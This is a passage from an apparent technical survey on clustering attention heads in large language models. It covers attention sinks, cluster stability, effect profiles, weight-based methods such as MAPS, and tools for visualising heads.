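If the two heads that differed by 0.278 bits each put 0.9 on the first token, the sink, and split the remaining 0.1 in the same proportions as before, their weights become (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.9, 0.02, 0.08), and the divergence falls to 0.028 bits. If the sink's value vector is very short, as it often is, the heads' outputs may still differ as much as before relative to their size.

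Correlation hides the difference even more. Without the sink, the heads' weights have a correlation of −1 because their preferences are opposite. Including the sink raises the correlation to 0.993.

Dropping the first token and renormalising restores the 0.278 bits, but it also magnifies nearly inactive heads, as it does when averaging heads. Two heads with weights of (0.998, 0.0016, 0.0004) and (0.998, 0.0004, 0.0016) would then also differ by 0.278 bits. As a result, many such heads could form clusters based on noise.

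Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2 small gives 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and that some heads give it more than 97%. To calculate entropy, they excluded positions that gave the first token more than 90% of their attention and renormalised the weights on the other tokens. *Learn from the Past* (2025) reports that the similarity between attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shifts markedly at the same 90% level, which gives the cutoff some support. A head that exceeds 90% at almost every position will have few positions left, so it makes sense to put such heads in a separate "mostly sink" group before clustering. For the other heads, the share of attention given to the first token can be a separate feature.

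Taking logarithms of the weights also reduces the sink's influence, but it has the same drawback as renormalising. On a log scale, the step from 0.0004 to 0.0016 is as large as the step from 0.2 to 0.8.

### How many clusters, and how stable

The clustering error of k-means, the total squared distance from heads to their centres, always falls as the number of clusters rises. The elbow method picks the number at which the fall levels off. The silhouette score instead compares a head's average distance *a* to its own cluster with its average distance *b* to the nearest other cluster:

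$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 means that the head lies between two clusters.

Researchers often choose the number of clusters that is easiest to interpret. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, used three because this put heads that attend at fixed distances and heads that favour certain amino acids in separate clusters. The clusters had 62, 28 and 12 heads, and the smallest contained the heads that match repeated sequences.

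Guan and colleagues chose four clusters from a plot, then tested their stability with a method from von Luxburg's *Clustering Stability* (2010). They fitted the clustering ten times on random halves of the data and counted the heads that landed in the same cluster every time. These made up 96.0% of heads in pretrained BERT-large and 94.4% to 96.3% in three versions fine-tuned on different tasks, so the assignments barely depend on the sample. Three or five clusters were also stable, but the team kept four because people could interpret them.

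Choosing the number of clusters, *k*, by stability can give the wrong answer. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three true clusters, two of which are close together. With *k* = 2, k-means merges those two every time, so the result is stable but wrong. In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009), von Luxburg justifies choosing *k* by stability only when the clusters are well separated.

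Attention heads may not form separate clusters. Suppose 384 heads are spread evenly along one feature, such as average attention distance. With *k* = 2, k-means splits the range near the middle, and in ten fits on random halves of the heads, about 95% of heads would fall on the same side every time. With *k* = 4, roughly 75% would stay in the same cluster. Guan and colleagues' 96% for four clusters therefore suggests more structure than an even spread along a line, but a high percentage alone doesn't show that there are gaps between the clusters.

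Unequal cluster sizes also inflate agreement. Two unrelated ways of splitting heads into groups of 90% and 10% would agree on 82% of heads by chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance agreement.

A useful check for distinct types of head is to shuffle each feature's values among the heads and cluster again. Shuffling keeps the range of every feature but breaks up any combinations of values that define a type. If the clustering error is no lower on the real data than on the shuffled data, there is little evidence of types. Algorithms that can leave heads unassigned are safer than k-means, which assigns every head to a group.

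### Clusterings of larger decoders

Most clusterings of decoders aim to save computation. In *CHAI*, Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024) grouped the heads in each layer by the correlation of their attention weights, so that one head per group could compute the weights for all. In one layer of LLaMA-7B, on a single sentence, they found two pairs of heads and a third cluster of the other 28, with correlations above 0.95 within each cluster. They noticed that many of this model's heads attend to the first token. The large cluster may therefore consist mostly of heads with a sink, since heads with opposite preferences had a correlation of 0.993 in the example above.

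Elbow plots on 1,024 web texts gave many clusters in early layers and few in the last ones. Agarwal and colleagues then compared fixed groups with groups chosen for each prompt after its first five tokens. These are the average changes in accuracy over five benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Fixed groups | Groups chosen for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | −3.1 | −1.1 |
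| LLaMA-33B | −1.4 | +0.1 |

Choosing groups for each prompt did better than using fixed groups in all three models, which is good evidence that some heads change groups with the text. Sharing the heads' values as well as their attention weights reduced accuracy much more than sharing the weights alone, so heads with similar patterns can still produce different outputs.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Prefilling for Long-Context LLMs via Sparse Pattern Sharing*, found more stable groups in a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. For example, three heads in layers 18, 22 and 25 all had staircase-shaped patterns on a dialogue task. On a code-debugging task, their patterns changed shape but still resembled one another. To form the groups, Peng, Fu and colleagues compressed each pattern with a neural network, then used hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest heads until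 the remaining distances exceed a threshold. They put heads unlike any others into separate noise clusters.

Each head was represented by the blocks that receive most of its attention. The similarity of two heads was the number of these blocks they share divided by the number that either head uses. Many pairs scored above 0.5. This measure excludes shared zeros but still counts shared sinks. If two heads each use three blocks and share only the block containing the sink and the block containing nearby tokens, they score 0.5.

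The clusters came from a single text. While the model runs, the method checks similarity again before sharing a pattern, and it excludes very sparse heads. Most heads used a standard fallback pattern, so the result doesn't show that most heads belong to a lasting group. The average benchmark score was slightly higher with sharing (39.1) than without it (38.7).

The two studies may be compatible. Fixed groups preserved most of the accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, so most heads may stay grouped with the same heads while a minority change groups.

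Other studies start from predefined types. *MInference 1.0* (2024) sorts the heads of long-context models into three types by where they attend: A-shape (the first tokens and the nearest ones), vertical-slash (particular tokens and tokens at particular distances) and block-sparse (scattered blocks of tokens). Using predefined types makes results easy to compare between models, but it can't reveal types that weren't defined in advance.

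### Discovering patterns at scale

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied far more patterns. They ran the 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2, a family of decoders for code, on Java files outside the models' training data. Every input had 256 tokens.

They first trained an image model on 72 million attention patterns, hiding half of the patches in each pattern and training the model to fill them in. They took logarithms of the attention weights beforehand because the few tokens with very high attention otherwise corrupted the reconstructions. The image model turns each pattern into 512 numbers. It also reconstructed patterns from StarCoder2 models, which weren't in its training data, with only a modest increase in error.

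The clustering covered ten code-completion tasks, such as filling in a variable name, a number or a closing bracket, and a control with random tokens. With 10,000 inputs per task, the smallest model alone produced 79.2 million patterns, too many to cluster together, so the researchers clustered each head's roughly 110,000 patterns separately. They reduced the 512 numbers to 8 with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar items close together, then applied HDBSCAN, which groups items in dense regions and can leave others unassigned.

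Each resulting cluster groups one head's patterns on different inputs, not different heads. The clusters show how many kinds of pattern a head produces. Most heads in the 3B model produced only a few kinds. Many heads in the 7B model produced more, especially in later layers, while fewer heads in the 15B model were this varied.

Some clusters contained familiar diagonal and vertical lines. Others contained squares with bright diagonals, which the researchers believe nobody had described before. The squares did not appear in the examples from random tokens, so they probably depend on structure in the code. The method grouped diagonals together regardless of position, but it put small and large squares in separate clusters.

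Katzy and colleagues then used the cluster that each head's attention pattern fell into to predict whether StarCoder2's completion was correct. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 55% to 60% for variable names, strings and true/false values, and just over 70% for line endings in the 15B model. Attention patterns therefore help predict errors, but on most tasks not well enough to give a reliable warning.

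They also set to zero the heads that were most informative for these predictions. The best result, for line endings in the 15B model, was a net gain of 271 correct answers on 2,000 inputs, or 13.6 percentage points. This overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because they chose 1,000 inputs that the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. If a model were already right 90% of the time, the same rates of corrected and newly wrong answers would add at most 2.7 points. Zeroing too many of these heads left no correct answers.

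### Prompt length and position

Guan and colleagues' windows are wider in longer texts. A head that attends 20 tokens back falls into the third window in a text of 128 tokens, where each window covers 8 tokens, but into the first in a text of 1,600 tokens. Mixing texts of different lengths could therefore split similar heads or make a consistent head look variable. Windows with fixed boundaries, such as 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15 tokens back, avoid this. Positions near the start of a text can't reach the far windows, so it helps to leave those positions out.

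*FlexPrefill* (2025) found that attention in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was sparser on longer inputs, meaning that a smaller share of token pairs mattered. Average attention distance may be a steadier way to compare heads across input lengths. In Qwen2.5 7B, *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) found much the same layout of short- and long-distance heads from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens.

A fixed template can also make different heads look identical. If a name is always five tokens before the last position, a head that attends to names and a head that always attends five tokens back will have the same attention weights at the last position. Varying the number of words between the name and the last position distinguishes the two heads.

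### Plots that invent gaps

Guan and colleagues chose four clusters after t-SNE, a method for drawing complex data on a flat plot, showed four groups. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weakly separated. In one example, the plot shows two obvious groups although all the data points are almost equally far apart. Clear groups in a t-SNE plot are therefore poor evidence that the data has clusters, or of how many it has.

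Multidimensional scaling is designed to preserve the distances themselves, but two dimensions are often too few. For example, four heads that are all equally far apart can't be drawn that way in two dimensions. It is safer to cluster the original features or distances and use the plot only to display the result. Katzy and colleagues clustered after a UMAP reduction, so repeating their clustering on a sample without UMAP would show whether the groups depend on it.

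### Heads that change pattern

*VSPrefill* (2026) shows attention maps from Qwen3 4B that differ visibly between prompts. Averaging over prompts hides such changes, so k-means could group a head that has two distinct patterns with heads that behave quite differently. Adding variability across prompts as a feature helps flag heads whose patterns change.

A fuller solution is to cluster individual patterns, as Katzy and colleagues did, but to pool a random sample from all heads so that the same clusters apply to every head. The user can then assign the remaining patterns to these clusters and describe each head by how often it produces each one. For example, a head might be 70% sink and 30% repetition, and two heads with similar proportions would be close together.

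### Inspecting the members

A cluster may reflect only the model's architecture. *VSPrefill* found very similar patterns among query heads that share keys and values, so listing each head's layer and key-value group will show whether a cluster extends beyond one such group.

Labels also need to be compared with simpler explanations. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connects grammatically related words. The highest-scoring head in GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 (both counted from zero), scored 42%. That score alone doesn't justify the label "syntax", because the head nearly always attends to the previous token, with a variability of only 0.004, and neighbouring words in those texts are grammatically related 42% of the time.

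## Clustering heads by causal effect and by weights

Heads clustered together by attention pattern can push a prediction in opposite directions, because their outputs may differ. Researchers can instead group heads by how removing them harms the model's predictions, or by the operations encoded in their weights. The evidence so far suggests that similar attention patterns predict similar effects well for a few narrow types of head, but only weakly for the rest.

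### Effect profiles

An effect profile lists how much a head matters for each of several tasks. For head $h$ and $T$ tasks, it is

$$e_h=(\Delta_{h,1},\ \Delta_{h,2},\ \ldots,\ \Delta_{h,T}),$$

where each entry is the average drop in the right answer's log-probability when the head is ablated. Scores from Causal Head Gating can fill the same vector, preferably averaged over seeds.

The usual distance between profiles is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores the profiles' lengths:

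| Profiles compared | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0) and (0.04, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0 |
| (0.04, 0, 0) and (0, 0.04, 0) | 0.06 | 1 |

Cosine distance groups the first two heads, which both matter only for task 1, although one matters ten times as much as the other. Euclidean distance would instead group the two weak heads, which matter for different tasks.

However, cosine distance also treats noise as a real effect. Suppose each entry has a standard error of 0.03. A head with no effect could measure (0.03, 0, 0) by chance and look identical to the strong head. A head should therefore enter the clustering only if its profile is longer than noise alone would produce. With three independent, normally distributed errors, 5% of pure-noise profiles are longer than 2.8 standard errors, or 0.084 here, so only the strong head passes. With nine times as many prompts,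 the standard error falls to 0.01 and the threshold to 0.028, so the weak head passes too. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 5% threshold would still admit about 50 heads with no effect, so a stricter one is safer.

Few heads may remain after filtering by causal effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the distribution of heads' causal effects peaks at zero and has a long tail of larger values.

Profiles also take many runs to measure, about 2 million to ablate 1,024 heads separately on 100 prompts from each of 20 tasks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) also tries a method that needs fewer runs. It zeroes 32 heads at a time under 256 random masks, then estimates each head's effect with a regression that keeps only 20 heads per group of tasks. This works best when few heads matter and their effects are additive, but the effects of redundant heads aren't additive.

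The choice of tasks also affects the clusters. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) clustered 22 tasks by which heads were unusually active on them, and found the same five groups in nine models. The easy and hard versions of one science test were always in the same group. Including both versions in a head's profile counts much the same ability twice, so it makes sense to average similar tasks before clustering heads.

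### Reading operations from weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe a method called MAPS that needs no prompts. It uses a head's OV matrix, $W_{VO}$, to calculate which output tokens the head would promote if it attended to a given input token:

$$M=E\,W_{VO}\,U,$$

where $E$ holds the token embeddings and $U$ converts the residual stream into token scores. Suppose the embedding of "France" is (1, 0) and the OV matrix turns it into (0, 2). If the output vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" are (0, 1.5) and (1, 0), the head gives "Paris" a score of 3 and "Rome" a score of 0.

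To test for an operation such as country to capital, MAPS takes a list $D_R$ of token pairs and counts how often the right target ranks among the head's top $k$ outputs:

$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbb{1}\left[t\in\mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\right].$$

Here $M_s$ is the row for input token $s$, and $k$ is usually 10, or 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head that promotes the right capital for 30 of 100 countries scores 0.30. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing an operation if it scores at least 0.15, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. Reversing the signs in $M$ finds heads that suppress the target.

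They applied this to 20 operations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B, covering factual knowledge, grammar and word relations, translation, and simple procedures such as copying. They also ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head's output promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, when each head attended only to the word itself, the correlation between the scores from weights and from outputs was 0.71 to 0.95 for most operations. With normal attention, the correlation for finding a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The scores from weights measure what a head can do with a token, without accounting for whether the head attends to it.

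For the causal check, they removed the heads with the highest scores for an operation and tested the model on questions that required it. They compared this with removing the same number of random heads, and also tested the model on control tasks that used other operations. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Operation | Before | Random heads removed | Its heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing its heads |
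|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.92, 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that the scores identify heads the model uses for capitals and names. The comparative heads are less specific, because removing them also cut accuracy on control tasks by almost a third. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models, but they still exceeded both baselines for 9 of 11 operations. The heads that MAPS finds are mostly in the middle and upper layers, but the random heads weren't matched by layer.

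MAPS can also suggest operations that nobody listed in advance. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix enlarges most, lists the top five outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and human judges agreed with it 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed.

To cluster heads by weights, a user can treat each head's 20 operation scores and their 20 suppressive versions as its profile. The clusters would miss anything that pairs of single tokens can't express, such as idioms or position. They would also cover early layers poorly, because the vectors there may not yet correspond to output tokens.

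Another weight-based method groups heads that can pass information to each other. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how strongly the directions that one component writes overlap with those that a later one reads:

$$C=\frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

Here $W$ is the writer's output matrix, $R$ is the matrix through which the later component reads, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Building the full map for Pythia 6.9B took 11 minutes on one consumer GPU. Heads in the same community may work together, but they don't necessarily do the same thing.

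### Grouping heads by how they develop

Heads that end up with different functions may also develop differently during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, track this with a measure of how much information a head's weights hold. They freeze the rest of the model, sample small changes to one head's weights that keep the loss low, and calculate

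$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\right),$$

where $\ell(w^*)$ is the loss with the current weights, the expectation covers the sampled changes, and $n\beta$ is a constant, set to 30. If the average loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2, the coefficient is 6. Repeating this at many points in training gives a curve for each head, and k-means can then cluster the curves.

In a two-layer model with 16 heads and no MLP blocks, the clusters matched head types that the researchers had separately identified using attention and ablation. In the second layer, the two induction heads separated from the rest. The clusters mostly carried over to three further training runs. With only eight heads per layer, though, the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. The final coefficients also ranked heads in nearly the same order as resample ablation.

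The method would take a lot of compute for a large decoder. It needs saved checkpoints from training, and with these settings it takes 800 sampling steps per head at each checkpoint, or about 819,000 steps per checkpoint for 1,024 heads.

### The main named types

Most named head types come from a specific test rather than from clustering. The table gives four common ones.

| Type | Test | Causal evidence |
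|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | High average attention to the token just before | None from the test itself |
| Induction | On a random sequence repeated twice, attends to the token that followed the current token's first appearance, and promotes it | Removing a community that contained all five known induction heads destroyed 94.7% of in-context copying in Wang's test |
| Retrieval | Attends most to the passage token that the model is copying | *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* reports that removing these heads makes models miss the passage, while removing random heads does not |
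| Function-vector | Restores the right answer when its output replaces the one from a prompt with scrambled examples | In 17 models, removing the top-ranked 12.5% of heads cut accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads |

The repetition head in "Marie Curie and Marie" is an induction head, and the earlier-layer mark it relies on usually comes from a previous-token head. The 94.7% can't be credited to the induction heads alone, because the community also included other heads.

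*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the test for function-vector heads in GPT-J. The model sees examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, but with the answers scrambled. The researchers replace one head's output with its average on correct examples and measure the gain in the right answer's probability:

$$P(y\mid\text{scrambled prompt},\ o_h\leftarrow\bar o_h)-P(y\mid\text{scrambled prompt}).$$

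Averaging this over tasks gives the head's score. The sum of the top heads' average outputs is the function vector, and adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples.

The heads that represent a concept may not be the ones that produce the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also ranked heads by how consistently their outputs represent a concept across prompt formats. The top 20 heads in this ranking had almost no overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads, although both sets were in similar layers.

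### Broader taxonomies

The 2024 survey by Zheng and colleagues sorts the many named types of head into four stages: recalling knowledge, identifying information in the context, reasoning, and preparing the answer for expression. The stages come from an analogy with human problem-solving rather than from clustering heads. They are a useful index to the literature, but a head with several functions could belong to more than one stage.

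In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) assign heads to eight functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall, calculation and logical reasoning. GPT-4o split 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one function, and people checked the labels. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the function from the heads' outputs, and ranked heads by their contribution to its decision. A high rank shows that a head's output carries information about the function, but not that the model uses that information.

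They therefore multiplied the selected heads' outputs by a small factor such as 0.001 and compared the new answers with the original ones. These are the percentages of answers that stayed similar in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Function | Random heads suppressed | Function's heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.7 | 8.2 |
| Knowledge recall | 83.8 | 38.4 |
| Calculation | 83.1 | 66.2 |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7 | 4.7 |

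Most, but not all, results for the other five models show the same pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, suppressing the calculation heads changed fewer answers to calculation questions than suppressing random heads did (80.1% of answers stayed similar, compared with 69.7% for random heads).

The evidence that each set is specific to its function is weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing retrieval heads left 33.3% of knowledge-recall answers similar, which was fewer than when recall heads were suppressed, though a second similarity measure gave the opposite order. Ma and colleagues also shifted heads' outputs towards their average on questions the model answered correctly. This raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on 49 retrieval questions from 51% to 69%, but gains on 100 mathematics problems were at most two, which could easily be chance.

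### Do similar patterns mean similar effects?

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* provides the best evidence for a link in large decoders. It used puzzles in which a model completes a sequence such as AAABAAA. It clustered 20 heads in Llama 3.1 70B whose outputs resembled human brain recordings, and found one cluster that attended to repeated symbols and another that attended to the symbol appearing only once. It then ranked every head in 17 models by similarity to each cluster's average pattern and removed heads in that order.

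Removing repetition-like heads cut accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing heads that resembled the other cluster was usually less harmful than random removal. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 of these heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%. The pattern therefore helps predict a head's importance, although the random heads weren't matched by layer. The study removed heads cumulatively, so it doesn't show whether individual heads within a group have similar effects.

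Heads with the same attention pattern can also have different effects. Suppose two heads have identical patterns and give "Curie" an attention weight of 0.8, but one head's OV matrix adds 2 to the "Curie" logit per unit of attention and the other's subtracts 1. The heads then contribute 1.6 and −0.8 to that logit. GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds, some that copy names from the context and others that suppress them, and MAPS correctly identified both. Between 20% and 36% of the heads it classified in larger models suppress at least one type of target.

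*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates attention from values more directly. Head 4 of layer 11 worked against the right answer on two rule-learning tasks. Shuffling the values while keeping the head's attention weights fixed sharply reduced this effect. On antonyms, removing the same head lowered the right answer's logit, so the head helped there.

Heads with different patterns can also have similar effects. A previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it attend to different positions, but removing either can stop the model from copying. Their effect profiles may therefore be almost identical, just as both heads in the dependent pair described earlier had an ablation score of 2.

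### Measuring the match

To measure the match across a whole model, a user can cluster the same heads once by attention pattern and once by effect profile, then compare the two sets of labels with the adjusted Rand index. The index counts pairs of heads that share a cluster in both groupings and corrects for chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E},\qquad E=\frac{PQ}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of heads, $P$ is the number of pairs of heads that share a pattern cluster, $Q$ is the number that share an effect cluster, and $S$ is the number that share both. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

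Suppose eight heads are split into two pattern clusters of four, and the same heads are split into two effect clusters of four. Each pattern cluster has three heads in one effect cluster and one in the other. Then $P=Q=12$, $S=6$ and $E=5.14$, so the index is only 0.125, although six of the eight heads match. Shuffling the labels gives an index at least this high 49% of the time. With 80 heads in the same proportions, the index is 0.24, and fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give an index that high.

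Heads in the same layer tend to have similar patterns and may also have similar effects, so the shuffling should stay within layers:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.metrics import adjusted_rand_score

def pattern_effect_match(pattern, effect, layer, n=1000):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    real = adjusted_rand_score(pattern, effect)
    count = 0
    for _ in range(n):
        s = effect.copy()
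        for l in np.unique(layer):
            i = np.flatnonzero(layer == l)
            s[i] = s[rng.permutation(i)]
        count += adjusted_rand_score(pattern, s) >= real
    return real, (count + 1) / (n + 1)
```

The three inputs are arrays with one entry per head, and the second result is a p-value. The arrays should include only heads above the noise threshold, and the patterns and effects should come from different prompts.

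Clustering effects separately on two halves of the prompts and comparing the results shows how high the index could realistically be. If the two halves agree at only 0.4, an index of 0.3 between patterns and effects is a close match. In models with grouped-query attention, it is also worth repeating the test with one head from each key-value group, because shared weights alone could raise the index. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implement the same operations in Llama 3.1, and such heads can also have similar patterns.

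No published study appears to have reported this index for a large decoder. The match between development and head type in the 16-head model is related, but that model is far too small to settle the question.

### Functions spread across heads

Clustering heads assumes that each head has one main function. A head that matters equally for two tasks might have the profile (0.2, 0.2, 0), which is at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the profile of a head that matters for only one of them. K-means would still have to put it in a single cluster. Some heads do combine functions. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", can also copy words and complete acronyms.

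In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that a layer's heads jointly hold many smaller attention units, which they call attention superposition. A unit may be spread over several heads, each of which may also contain parts of other units. To find the units, they train a replacement layer to reproduce the original's output from thousands of small heads, each writing in a single direction, of which only a few can be active at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 active at a time.

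Some units do very specific things. For "36+62=", three units together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In Pythia-160M, one unit repeats the word "you" when the context suggests it, and two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this unit.

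He and colleagues also counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, but it is about half according to these counts.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports similar evidence from an image model, where contributions to the output were barely more concentrated in the actual heads than in random groups of the same dimensions.

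In one test on Pythia-160M, the units left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Many units share query and key weights, so they aren't fully independent, and most are never active. Training also forces the output into sparse, one-directional pieces, so the method itself may produce some of the neat separation. Clustering the units wouldn't make a large model easier to summarise, because Llama 3.1 8B would have about a million of them in place of 1,024 heads. Heads remain the practical choice for pruning and for a first overview, but a head that fits no cluster well may contain several units that need separate descriptions.

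## Browsing thousands of heads interactively

Scores and clusters narrow the choice of heads, but someone still has to inspect the heads, and a large model has too many to show at once. LLaMA-2 70B has 5,120 heads. If they share a 3,840 × 2,160 pixel display evenly, each gets about 40 × 40 pixels, with no room for labels. For a 1,000-token text, each pixel then represents 25 × 25 attention weights. If one of those 625 weights is 0.9 and the rest are zero, their average is 0.0014 and the pixel looks blank. A tool for a model of this size therefore has to rank, group or filter the heads before drawing them.

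### Tools that show one text at a time

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, which has three views. The head view draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with one colour per head and heavier lines for larger weights. The model view shows every head's pattern as a thumbnail, in a table with one row per layer. The neuron view shows how the entries of a query and a key multiply to produce each weight. For one GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance, this view showed nearly identical queries at every token after the first, so the head's attention depends little on content.

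The model view quickly runs out of screen space. Vig's picture of it shows only 24 of the 144 heads in BERT-base. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each thumbnail would be 120 × 67 pixels on the display above, large enough to show every weight for texts of up to 67 tokens. According to its readme, *BertViz* runs in a notebook and supports most Hugging Face models, so it can display many current decoders. The latest release listed is 1.4.1.

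*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) draws each head as a circle, which takes less space than a thumbnail. The circle's colour shows whether the head's attention follows grammar or meaning, and its size shows the head's importance. A grid of 5,120 such circles would fit on the screen. A user can select several heads and compare their attention with the sentence's grammatical structure, and hovering over a word highlights it in the linked views.

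The overview's usefulness depends on the importance scores it shows. By default, Dodrio scores heads by attention confidence, which was close to 1 for every head in DistilBERT, so all the circles had the same size. Dodrio can use gradients of the attention weights instead.

*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The tool starts from BERT's classification token in the last layer and adds a link wherever any head's weight exceeds a user-set threshold. Despite its name, it doesn't compute maximum flow. Each layer forms a ring around the token, and colours show which links exist in one model or both. In one example, only the fine-tuned model linked the question word "what" to the answer. The design suits 12 layers of 12 heads. With 80 layers, each ring would be 13.5 pixels wide on the display above, too narrow to fit readable words and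 a separate mark for each of 64 heads.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) shows the information flow routes for one predicted token and leaves out heads that contributed little to that prediction. Clicking a link shows which head contributed most to it. Selecting a head then shows its attention map, its contribution map and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The values in the contribution map add up to the head's importance instead of to 1, so a head that attends mainly to a sink can have a dark attention map and a nearly empty contribution map. The developers tested models of up to 30 billion parameters on one machine and warn that models spread over several machines might not work.

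*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) combines a heat map of the tokens that each layer's vectors resemble with a diagram of the flow between layers. The diagram averages attention over heads, so a user can't inspect a single head. It also divides the flow using the simpler ratio of vector lengths, which matched gradients poorly in the RoPE models described earlier. A filter keeps only the strongest links, but a full diagram of 32 layers is still very tall, and the paper prints only the top five layers.

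InTraVisTo also lets the user change a vector and run the model again. Mistral 7B, asked to reverse 13843234, wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. Replacing part of one vector with the embedding of "8" changed the output to 432348313, the correct answer with an extra 3 at the end. The vector therefore affects the answer, but the test doesn't identify a head.

### Tools that show many texts

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, plot a head's queries and keys from 200 sentences together, about 10,000 points per head. All 144 heads of a 12-layer model appear as small plots in one table, and clicking a plot opens that head and then a single sentence. The aim is to place a query near the keys that it attends to. Two adjustments help with this without changing any attention weight. The first adds the same vector *v* to every key:

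$$\langle q,\,k_j+v\rangle=\langle q,k_j\rangle+\langle q,v\rangle.$$

The last term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. The second multiplies every query by a constant and divides every key by the same constant, which leaves the dot products unchanged.

After these adjustments, the rank correlation between query–key distance and dot product averaged −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 would be ideal. Nearby points can still come from different sentences, in which case neither can attend to the other. The plots also omit value vectors.

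Preparing one dataset took about three hours on an A100 GPU, or 75 seconds per head. At that rate, 1,024 heads would take 21 hours and 5,120 heads more than four days. The published version covers BERT, GPT-2 small and two vision transformers. For a decoder with rotary encoding, the user would need to plot the queries and keys after rotation.

Newer work has moved to larger decoders. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for studying how a head behaves across a whole dataset. According to the *headvis* repository, a user picks a head and sees the texts on which the head is most active, its attention patterns, scores such as entropy, and plots of its queries, keys, values and outputs. Anthropic describes the code as a reference implementation that it doesn't maintain.

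Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts a version of HeadVis that is easier to use. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced it in June, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads in total. For Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia's *HeadVis* can list the top heads by induction score, previous-token score, entropy or attention to the current token. None of these metrics measures a head's effect on a prediction.

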